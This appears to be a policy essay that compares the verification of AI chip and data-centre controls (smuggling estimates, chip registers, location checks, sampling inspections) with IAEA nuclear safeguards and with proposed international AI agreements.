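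Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not published the count. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. For chips as for uranium, an unexplained gap in the accounts is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show where the missing items went. Nvidia was also auditing one of its own large customers, whereas the IAEA has no commercial interest in what it finds.

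Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful estimate of the total. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity, and estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with cases in indictments and news reports, discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, and scales them up to account for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The central estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, and the combined estimate was 660,000 by the end of 2025.

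| Evidence | H100-equivalents | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Believed to have reached China, according to the plea deal |
| Super Micro servers | About 141,000 | Alleged; one guilty plea, and the co-founder denies the charges |
| Megaspeed | About 111,000 | Alleged; the company denies smuggling, and Nvidia says it has found substantially all the chips |
| All public allegations | Almost 300,000 | Mostly unproven |
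| ChinaTalk estimate | 452,000 | 90% range: 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI estimate | 660,000 | 90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of diversion is detected. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the total would be eight times as large at 10% as at 80%. The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are also not fully independent. ChinaTalk's builds on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used parts of the same work for its grey-market calculation.

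Before the hearing, Nvidia had called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity but roughly a third of China's. Smuggled chips can therefore be few compared with a supplier's sales and still matter a great deal to the country that receives them.

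### Differences between the two objects

A chip register would list machines, but the IAEA's methods mostly deal with material. Comparing chips with uranium shows which of those methods would carry over.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What instruments can detect | Radiation, which also reveals the enrichment | Nothing distinctive |
| How inspectors establish the amount | Weighing and analysis, with some error | Counting, which can be exact |
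| Identity | Numbered cylinders, but anyone can divide or mix the contents | A separate serial number for each chip |
| Amount | Tonnes, mostly at known nuclear sites | Millions of chips, in thousands of buildings |
| Lawful uses | Few | Countless |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers for each controlled dual-use item | A single company at some steps of production |

The last row repeats the contrast that Sastry and colleagues draw: chips are easier to track than centrifuges. A government that wanted to record every advanced AI chip could start at a handful of factories, with TSMC's in Taiwan far ahead of the rest. No one could have recorded centrifuges this way, because many countries learned to make their own.

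Inspectors can also count chips, which is easier than weighing nuclear material. A chip is either in its slot or not, so a full count would reveal small losses of the kind that measurement error can hide at a large plutonium plant.

A register is less useful for AI chips than for uranium because chips have so many lawful uses. Highly enriched uranium at any undeclared site is suspicious, but a crate of AI chips in a warehouse usually means that somebody is building a data centre. Chips are also produced in very large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly 9,000 a day from one supplier, and someone would have to keep the entry for each chip up to date for years.

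### How a register would work

Baker (2023) describes the main parts of a chip inspection system in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. States or companies would declare their chips, inspectors would follow the chips from the factory to the data centre, and random checks would test whether the declarations were true.

The account would have to start when a chip is made. A standard silicon wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so a factory that used 10,000 wafers could have made at most about 600,000. Some chips always fail. If inspectors assumed that 65% worked and 75% actually did, the account would be missing 60,000 working chips before the first sale, so inspectors would have to count the rejects too. Uncertainty about how many chips work is the closest equivalent in chip production to the uncertainty in a plutonium plant's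 accounts.

Some checks on chip production already exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging companies to look into the customers for whom they make advanced chips. The November 2026 rule gives some chip designers fewer ways to show that their products fall outside the controls. McGuire says this will stop Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung.

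After chips leave the factory, the buyer and seller would both report each sale, and the register would compare their reports. Ordinary trade statistics show why this is useful. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices classify goods differently and do not always agree on where a shipment came from. With serial numbers in both reports, officials could identify the machines missing from one of them.

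Inspectors would then visit data centres, where they could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the register is missing and inspectors check n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one gap is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give

P = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The number of chips at the site hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The table gives the number of checks needed for the same 95% chance at other rates.

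| Share of chips missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 37% (Megaspeed, if the 50,000 were really gone) | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Seven checks would probably have exposed a gap of that size at Megaspeed if an independent inspector had a complete list of serial numbers and the right to choose which chips to see.

Percentages can mislead, however, because 1% of a very large stock is a lot of chips. The IAEA looks for a fixed amount, and a chip inspectorate could do the same. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, enough for one training run at California's threshold. If m chips are missing from a stock of N, inspectors need about 3N/m checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. For 10,000 missing from a world stock of 20 million, that is 6,000 checks, a manageable number. But if the compute needed for a given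 capability falls threefold a year, inspectors would need to look for about 3,300 missing chips after one year and 1,100 after two. The number of checks would rise ninefold over those two years even if the world stock stayed the same, and the stock is growing quickly.

Honest mistakes would cause trouble sooner. While training Llama 3, Meta recorded chip problems equal to about 1.5% of its chips over 54 days. If technicians had replaced a third of those chips without updating the register, a sample of 300 would contain one or two mismatches on average, even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors would need a quick way to settle such cases, or operators would learn to treat every finding as a clerical error.

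Inspectors would also need to confirm that they are looking at the right machines. According to the Super Micro indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was checking on servers that were supposedly in storage but had already gone to China. A serial number on a label gives weak protection against this. It is safer to have the chip prove its identity with a secret key built in by the manufacturer.

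Even with a perfect sample, inspectors can test only the chips that someone has declared. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had left the lawful supply chain by the end of 2025, and no data centre would declare them. The manufacturers' sales records would at least give an upper limit on how many chips are missing, which inspectors don't have for Iran's uranium.

### Chips that report where they are

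A chip with a built-in key could also help to show its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after time t comes from a distance of at most

d = c × t / 2

where c is 300,000 km per second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out the Chinese mainland. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network delays also make a chip seem further away than it is. The method therefore works best with many servers close to the places where chips should be.

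Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A voluntary check helps an honest owner show where the chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips. BIS does not list such a condition in its summary of the November 2026 rule. McGuire expects Congress to pass several export-control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

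Location checks would mostly help with future chips, since those already in use may lack the necessary features. They also would not detect rental, because a chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing uses remotely all day would pass every check. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, treats smuggling and remote access as parts of the same problem. However, an inspector could detect smuggling from a chip's location alone, but would need to know who the customer is to detect rental.

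Renting chips closely resembles buying enrichment services. Many countries with nuclear power stations own no centrifuges and pay a foreign plant to enrich uranium for them. The plant knows what enrichment the customer has ordered because it makes the product. A cloud company may know only how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but it can cut the customer off at once, which is impossible once a chip has crossed the border.

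### Can anyone withhold the chips?

Horowitz and Kahn objected in AI Frontiers that AI has no input that a group of states can reliably withhold the way they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. If they are right, a register would track something that anyone determined enough could still get.

China's own production of AI computing power is expected to fall far short of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and it considers these figures very aggressive. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage would fall because Nvidia is improving its chips faster than Huawei and also making more of them. A lower estimate from CNAS, quoted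 in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Measured in H100-equivalents, Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone were about five times that.

Controls on chipmaking equipment explain much of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that they make it more expensive for China to produce chips in the numbers that frontier training requires. It also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

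Chinese users can often still get restricted Nvidia chips. The central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is well above what CNAS expected Huawei to make in all of 2026. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses trade and company records, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were probably still reaching Chinese users. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. He also cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

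Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how far American policy could change this. It compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity available to Chinese companies, including what they rent, under two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, it restricts rental, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

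| Size of the US lead | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a big difference in 2027, before China can build many more factories. By 2030, China's success in making chips matters about as much as anything Washington does. A fivefold lead could result from loose controls and slow Chinese production, or from strict controls and fast production. Huang and others argue that tighter controls would speed up China's drive for self-reliance. If so, strict controls with slow production are the least likely combination in the table. But China has been limiting its purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them, so the drive does not depend on controls alone.

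These figures suggest that the United States and its allies can deny China a large share of the world's computing power but cannot leave it with none. Horowitz and Kahn are right about the second point, but their contrast with nuclear weapons is weaker, because exporters could not reliably withhold the means of enrichment either, as Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes shows. No country has yet produced leading AI chips alone, and even China, with its huge industrial base and strong motive, remains far behind. Chips are therefore easier to withhold than centrifuges ever were, judged by how hard the equipment is to make at home.

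Controls on chips work best against a country that wants to lead in AI or run millions of AI agents, because those goals require so many chips. A capability that takes only 10^25 FLOP requires far fewer. The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global plea deal could perform that much computation in less than six months.

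## Iraq's hidden programme and proposals to inspect AI data centres

Random checks on registered chips reveal nothing about unregistered ones. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem until 1991, because they checked what governments declared. Iraq, a member of the NPT, had declared only part of its nuclear work.

### Next door to the inspectors

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the fuel in its research reactors. As Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Iraq was running its secret programme in buildings next to the declared ones.

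After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons work and sent the IAEA to find out how much there was. Inspectors learned that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that fire a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The lighter uranium-235 ions follow a curve about 0.6% tighter and land in a separate collector. The United States had used calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War but had since stopped using them to make bomb material. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with calutron parts. Iraq had also been developing a centrifuge with help from German engineers.

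Western intelligence agencies had not realised what the main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, was for, even though calutrons need large buildings and a lot of electricity and so should have been easier to find than centrifuges. A building's size helps analysts identify a plant only if they know what the building might contain.

Baker writes that Iraq nearly made nuclear weapons. By the time of the Gulf War, its calutrons had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a faster crash plan to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting, but the war came before Iraq could carry it out.

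### Why inspectors stayed at declared sites

The rules came from a standard agreement that the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s for NPT members without nuclear weapons. It required a state to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors verify the accounts, but it gave them little power to look anywhere else. Baker collects four explanations for this limit from other specialists. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They also thought most states would need help to build everything a bomb requires. Governments would not have accepted inspectors with access to their whole territory, and the agency had no good way to search for hidden sites.

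Baker notes that the specialists offer little evidence for these explanations. If these explanations are right, the negotiators relied on assumptions that were wrong or soon out of date. Intelligence agencies missed Iraq's programme, and more states were learning to build centrifuges. The agreements were also hard to fix, because each state had to ratify any major new powers for inspectors.

### The Additional Protocol

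After 1991 the IAEA began to use existing powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples and demanding the plans of new plants earlier. In 1997 it adopted the model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that each state concludes separately. A state with a protocol must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and every other building on its nuclear sites. That last requirement would have covered the secret buildings at Tuwaitha.

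Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take samples anywhere else in the country. A state that says it cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as at a neighbouring location.

Baker concludes that inspectors learn of suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and that the IAEA has no comprehensive search of its own. The protocol gives inspectors the right to follow up a tip, and other governments are more likely to believe the IAEA's findings than those of a rival's spies. But states can refuse to sign. Over half of the NPT's non-nuclear members had adopted a protocol when Baker wrote, and Iran had stopped applying its own in 2021.

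### A good record with few tests

Baker reviewed inspection under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker relied mainly on treaty texts, a textbook on safeguards, and reports by the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, and did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team. In each category, the strongest inspection system in wide use had no known major failure.

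Weaker inspection systems did much worse. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities under the original safeguards agreements without the IAEA noticing. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. It did catch North Korea understating how much plutonium it had processed. In Syria, it concluded that a building had very likely been a reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it.

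This contrast supports giving inspectors wide powers, but the strongest inspection systems have faced few serious challenges. Baker found only one state, Iran, that did undeclared nuclear work while applying an Additional Protocol. Inspectors sampled three suspected sites, at least some of them after tips from other governments, and found processed uranium particles at all three.

If a system catches each violation with probability p, its chance of catching n violations in a row is

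p^n

One success in one case therefore proves little, since even a system with a detection probability of p = 0.05 would succeed one time in twenty. The sensors that monitor nuclear tests have a longer record, having detected all six of North Korea's known explosions. Setting p^6 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.61, so a network that detected fewer than about 61% of tests would have had less than a 5% chance of detecting all six. But North Korea announced its tests, so they are a poor guide to how well the network would detect a test that a state was trying to hide.

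Nobody can count violations that are still secret, but Baker expects few of them, because a state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has reason to reveal it, and new leaders sometimes disclose what their predecessors hid. His argument is more convincing for finished weapons than for research. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force.

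### Four plans for AI

Several proposals would apply parts of this model to AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how to verify compliance with rules that governments would set. The British government's plan for a "Manchester Compact" appears in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

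| | What is declared | What inspectors check | How anyone would find undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA with Additional Protocol | Nuclear material, related sites, research and equipment factories | Material accounts, and other locations on request | Intelligence tips, then visits and samples |
| Belfield | Planned frontier training runs, large data centres, chip sales | Company documents, remote signals from chips, later random chips at the largest sites | Gaps in a chip register, location checks |
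| Scher and colleagues | AI chips, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP | Chips, with continuing physical access, and training methods | Intelligence, supply-chain and power data, whistleblowers, challenge inspections |
| Baker and colleagues | Models, data and code behind large-scale computing | Chip logs, network traffic, power readings, repeated calculations | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement |
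| Manchester Compact | Risks and incidents | How developers manage risks | Nothing announced |

Belfield's agency would grow in steps. Government AI safety institutes would test leading models and share their methods, and international summits would turn these into standards. The agency would then compare companies' conduct with their published promises and try out remote monitoring. One method is to send a coded challenge to a randomly chosen chip. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors might only check a few random chips for tampering with their monitoring features.

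The Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, because those that refused the agency's checks could not import large numbers of advanced chips. The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to non-nuclear states unless the material is under IAEA safeguards, and Belfield would apply the same principle to advanced chips. A chip register could start with reports from just six companies. If a chip went missing, auditors would hold its last recorded owner responsible. Later chips might need a regularly renewed digital permit to keep working, or have limited connections so that nobody could link thousands of them for training.

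A hidden data centre would thus show up mainly as a gap in the register. In 2024, Belfield considered smuggling relatively insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate suggests that the register would be missing a great many chips from the start. Belfield expects the agency to start without China because of rivalry with the United States, Chinese objections to export controls, and fear of espionage. Its inspectors would then visit only friendly countries. China could gain access to chips by accepting inspection, but until it did, the agency would learn little about China's AI industry, which is the second largest.

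### A limit of sixteen chips

The MIRI draft would put the United States and China jointly in charge. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Coalition officials would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. If each chip achieves 40% of 10^15 operations a second, as in the earlier examples, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the ban threshold.

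Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 290 such chips. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to computing capacity, they would draw about 250 kilowatts. A single diesel generator can supply that much, as it can for Kemp's small centrifuge plant. Power records and satellite images would therefore be little help in detecting the smallest violations, and the coalition would depend on chip records, informants and spies.

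Scher and colleagues accept the estimate of a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to

16 / 3^3 ≈ 0.6

after three years, so that even one chip would be too many. This is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and the draft's commentary estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments have long kept bomb designs secret, but the IAEA never had to stop scientists everywhere from improving the centrifuge, because better centrifuges don't reduce the amount of uranium in a bomb.

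Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would end the United States' lead, give governments powers they could abuse, and deprive people of useful technology. They think the danger justifies these drawbacks but say the political will does not yet exist.

### The weakest check

Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework and divided verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared computation, and that they have the properties the rules require. They must also account for all the computing at known data centres and establish that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips. The study covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of leading chips running for several months.

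A state that wants to cheat will exploit the task inspectors do worst. If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a violation at three of the tasks and a 30% chance at the fourth, they have a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat. Iraq benefited from this weakness, since better accounting at its declared sites would not have exposed the calutrons.

Several independent methods applied to the same task do add up. Three methods that each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre would together have a chance of

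1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

The study lists six such layers: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They are only partly independent in practice, because a government that intimidates whistleblowers can also coach interviewed staff.

A secret project is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If each of 300 insiders has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. With 20 insiders, the chance is 18%. As AI systems take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and insider reporting will become a weaker way to detect them.

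### What a chip is computing

Nuclear inspectors can learn most of what they need from a uranium cylinder's weight and enrichment. An AI chip looks the same whether it is training a banned model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out what it is computing. The evidence is in the developer's code, data and model weights, which are also the developer's most valuable secrets.

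One way to check a developer's account of a training run is to repeat some of the work. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. An inspector picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the calculation on a computer that both sides trust, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The inspector also needs an account of the chips' total computing time, because an operator could otherwise leave out a secret run. Repeating some of the reported work helps prevent the operator from filling that account with invented work.

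Suppose a training run of 10^26 FLOP has 10,000 intervals and the inspector repeats 100 of them. By the same formula as for missing chips, the chance of finding at least one false record is 99.4% if 5% of the records are false, and 63% if 1% are. Repeating the 100 intervals takes 10^24 FLOP, or about 290 chips running for 100 days. The results may differ slightly from the originals, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that margin.

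Under New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, arms inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid the design. The covers worked because the inspectors needed only the number. The equivalent in a data centre would be a sealed computer that reads the secret files and reports only whether the results match. The operator would have to trust the computer not to leak anything, and the inspector would have to trust that the operator had not altered it.

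Security features built into chips could give the most complete information, but a government may not trust chips designed by a rival's industry. Inspectors could add separate sensors or traffic recorders to existing machines, although the strongest recorders would need redesigned hardware.

Little of this was ready for use by mid-2025. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that many of the ideal methods were not yet feasible, but argued that inspectors with enough physical access could often manage without them. Drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues found in July 2025 that some chips already had useful security features, but that many of the other technologies did not exist or had never been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. They outlined a plausible answer to every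 problem they identified. Even so, they expected the technical layers to remain open to evasion until there was substantial progress, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation.

### Companies with secrets and governments that disagree

Private companies run many nuclear power stations, and their governments require them to let inspectors in. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, because anyone who copies the weights has the product. One site may also hold several companies' secrets, as Colossus 2 does for SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor.

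Precedents for protecting confidential information during inspections are mixed. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA history that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking safeguards information. But according to Belfield, the US drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. That treaty still has no inspection system.

Money is probably a smaller obstacle. The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, less than half a percent of what Colossus 2 cost. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as IAEA verification or less, not counting the development of new monitoring technology.

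Governments also disagree about what they would be inspecting for. They negotiated nuclear inspections after seeing what the bomb could do, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers have not yet occurred. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that Washington and Beijing have different concerns and that observers doubt they will act together. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) makes the same point in its title. Belfield replies that testing models can supply the missing evidence. It may, but a government that learns how powerful a rival's model is may decide to build a better one instead of negotiating.

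Britain is trying to start from principles that most governments could accept. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants safeguards in place before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Compact's core principle is that humans must always retain control of AI. Developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. The Prime Minister's Office announced no plan to declare or inspect chips or data centres, though Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. As announced, the Compact would cover developers who cooperate but do little to expose a state that hides a project. The United States may reject even this, since *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump rejects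 Britain's push for global AI rules.

### Waiting for a crisis

Iraq's programme persuaded governments to accept inspections they had previously considered intrusive. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could have a similar effect. They point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Baker advises building a limited inspection system before a crisis and making it easy to expand. The IAEA could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, but powers that required ratification took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing their treaty in stages, but they want the main limits in place before anyone trains a dangerous system, because they believe humanity might not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

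Even if a crisis were survivable, there might be too little time afterwards to agree on new rules. Six years passed between the Gulf War and the model Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall 729-fold in six years, and a rule written for large data centres at the start of negotiations could miss most of the relevant machines by the end.

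### The unequal bargain

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires its other members to forgo them. In return, it promises those members civil nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. Many of them feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states volunteered to open their own commercial plants to inspectors.

Belfield expects similar complaints about the Secure Chips Agreement. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips but have little AI regulation, might resent rules written by chip-producing countries. To address this, Belfield proposes giving the agency a second job, as the IAEA has, of spreading the technology's benefits. That may not satisfy a government that wants to train its own leading models.

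The MIRI draft would hold the United States and China to the same training limit as everyone else, which would remove the NPT's most obvious inequality. But the two would be the first members of the council that governs the treaty, and other states would join only as it expanded. A country with no frontier AI industry would give up its chance to build one, and it could not change the rules it had accepted.

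### Why most states never built a bomb

Motives may matter more than inspections. Baker cites a dataset that lists only seven non-nuclear NPT members that pursued a bomb while in the treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. There are more than 180 such members, but most could not have built a bomb. Kemp's history is better evidence of restraint, because the countries in it had mastered the centrifuge and most still did not build a weapon.

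Their motives varied. In 1976 South Korea, which relied on American troops for its defence, dropped a plan to buy a French plutonium plant under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil were rivals that had both developed enrichment in secret, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. If restraint depends mainly on alliances and relations with neighbours, better inspections would add little, and diplomats should concentrate on motives, as Kemp recommends. But inspections can also support restraint, because they allowed Argentina and Brazil to check that the other was keeping its side of the agreement.

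Countries would give up more by limiting AI training than by forgoing nuclear weapons. A country without the bomb can still have nuclear power, whereas a limit on training would also hold back commercial models. An ally's promise of access to its best models might also help by giving a country less reason to train its own, much as South Korea had less reason to build a bomb while American forces defended it. Fear could also restrain governments, but only if their leaders believe, as Scher and colleagues argue, that superintelligence would threaten its builder along with everyone else. Scher and colleagues say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025.

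### Inspecting regulators instead of data centres

Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy the bodies that set standards for aviation and telecommunications. Belfield describes a more developed version, the International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023. This organisation would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to oversee airlines. Each country would declare its laws and show that its regulator enforces them. The regulator would be responsible for finding any undeclared data centres.

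Relying on national regulators would require far fewer international inspectors and expose fewer secrets. This approach suits cases where the main danger comes from careless companies, because a competent regulator can demand records and enter buildings. It would fail against a government that was hiding its own project. Iraq's nuclear authorities, for example, could not have been relied on to report the calutrons, because they were running them.

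Under sector rules, a medicines regulator can test an AI system that recommends treatments, and a bank regulator can test one that approves loans, without knowing where it was trained. These rules also cover models that companies have downloaded, which controls on training do not. But they give officials no warning of a secret military project, and a criminal with a downloaded model has no reason to follow them.
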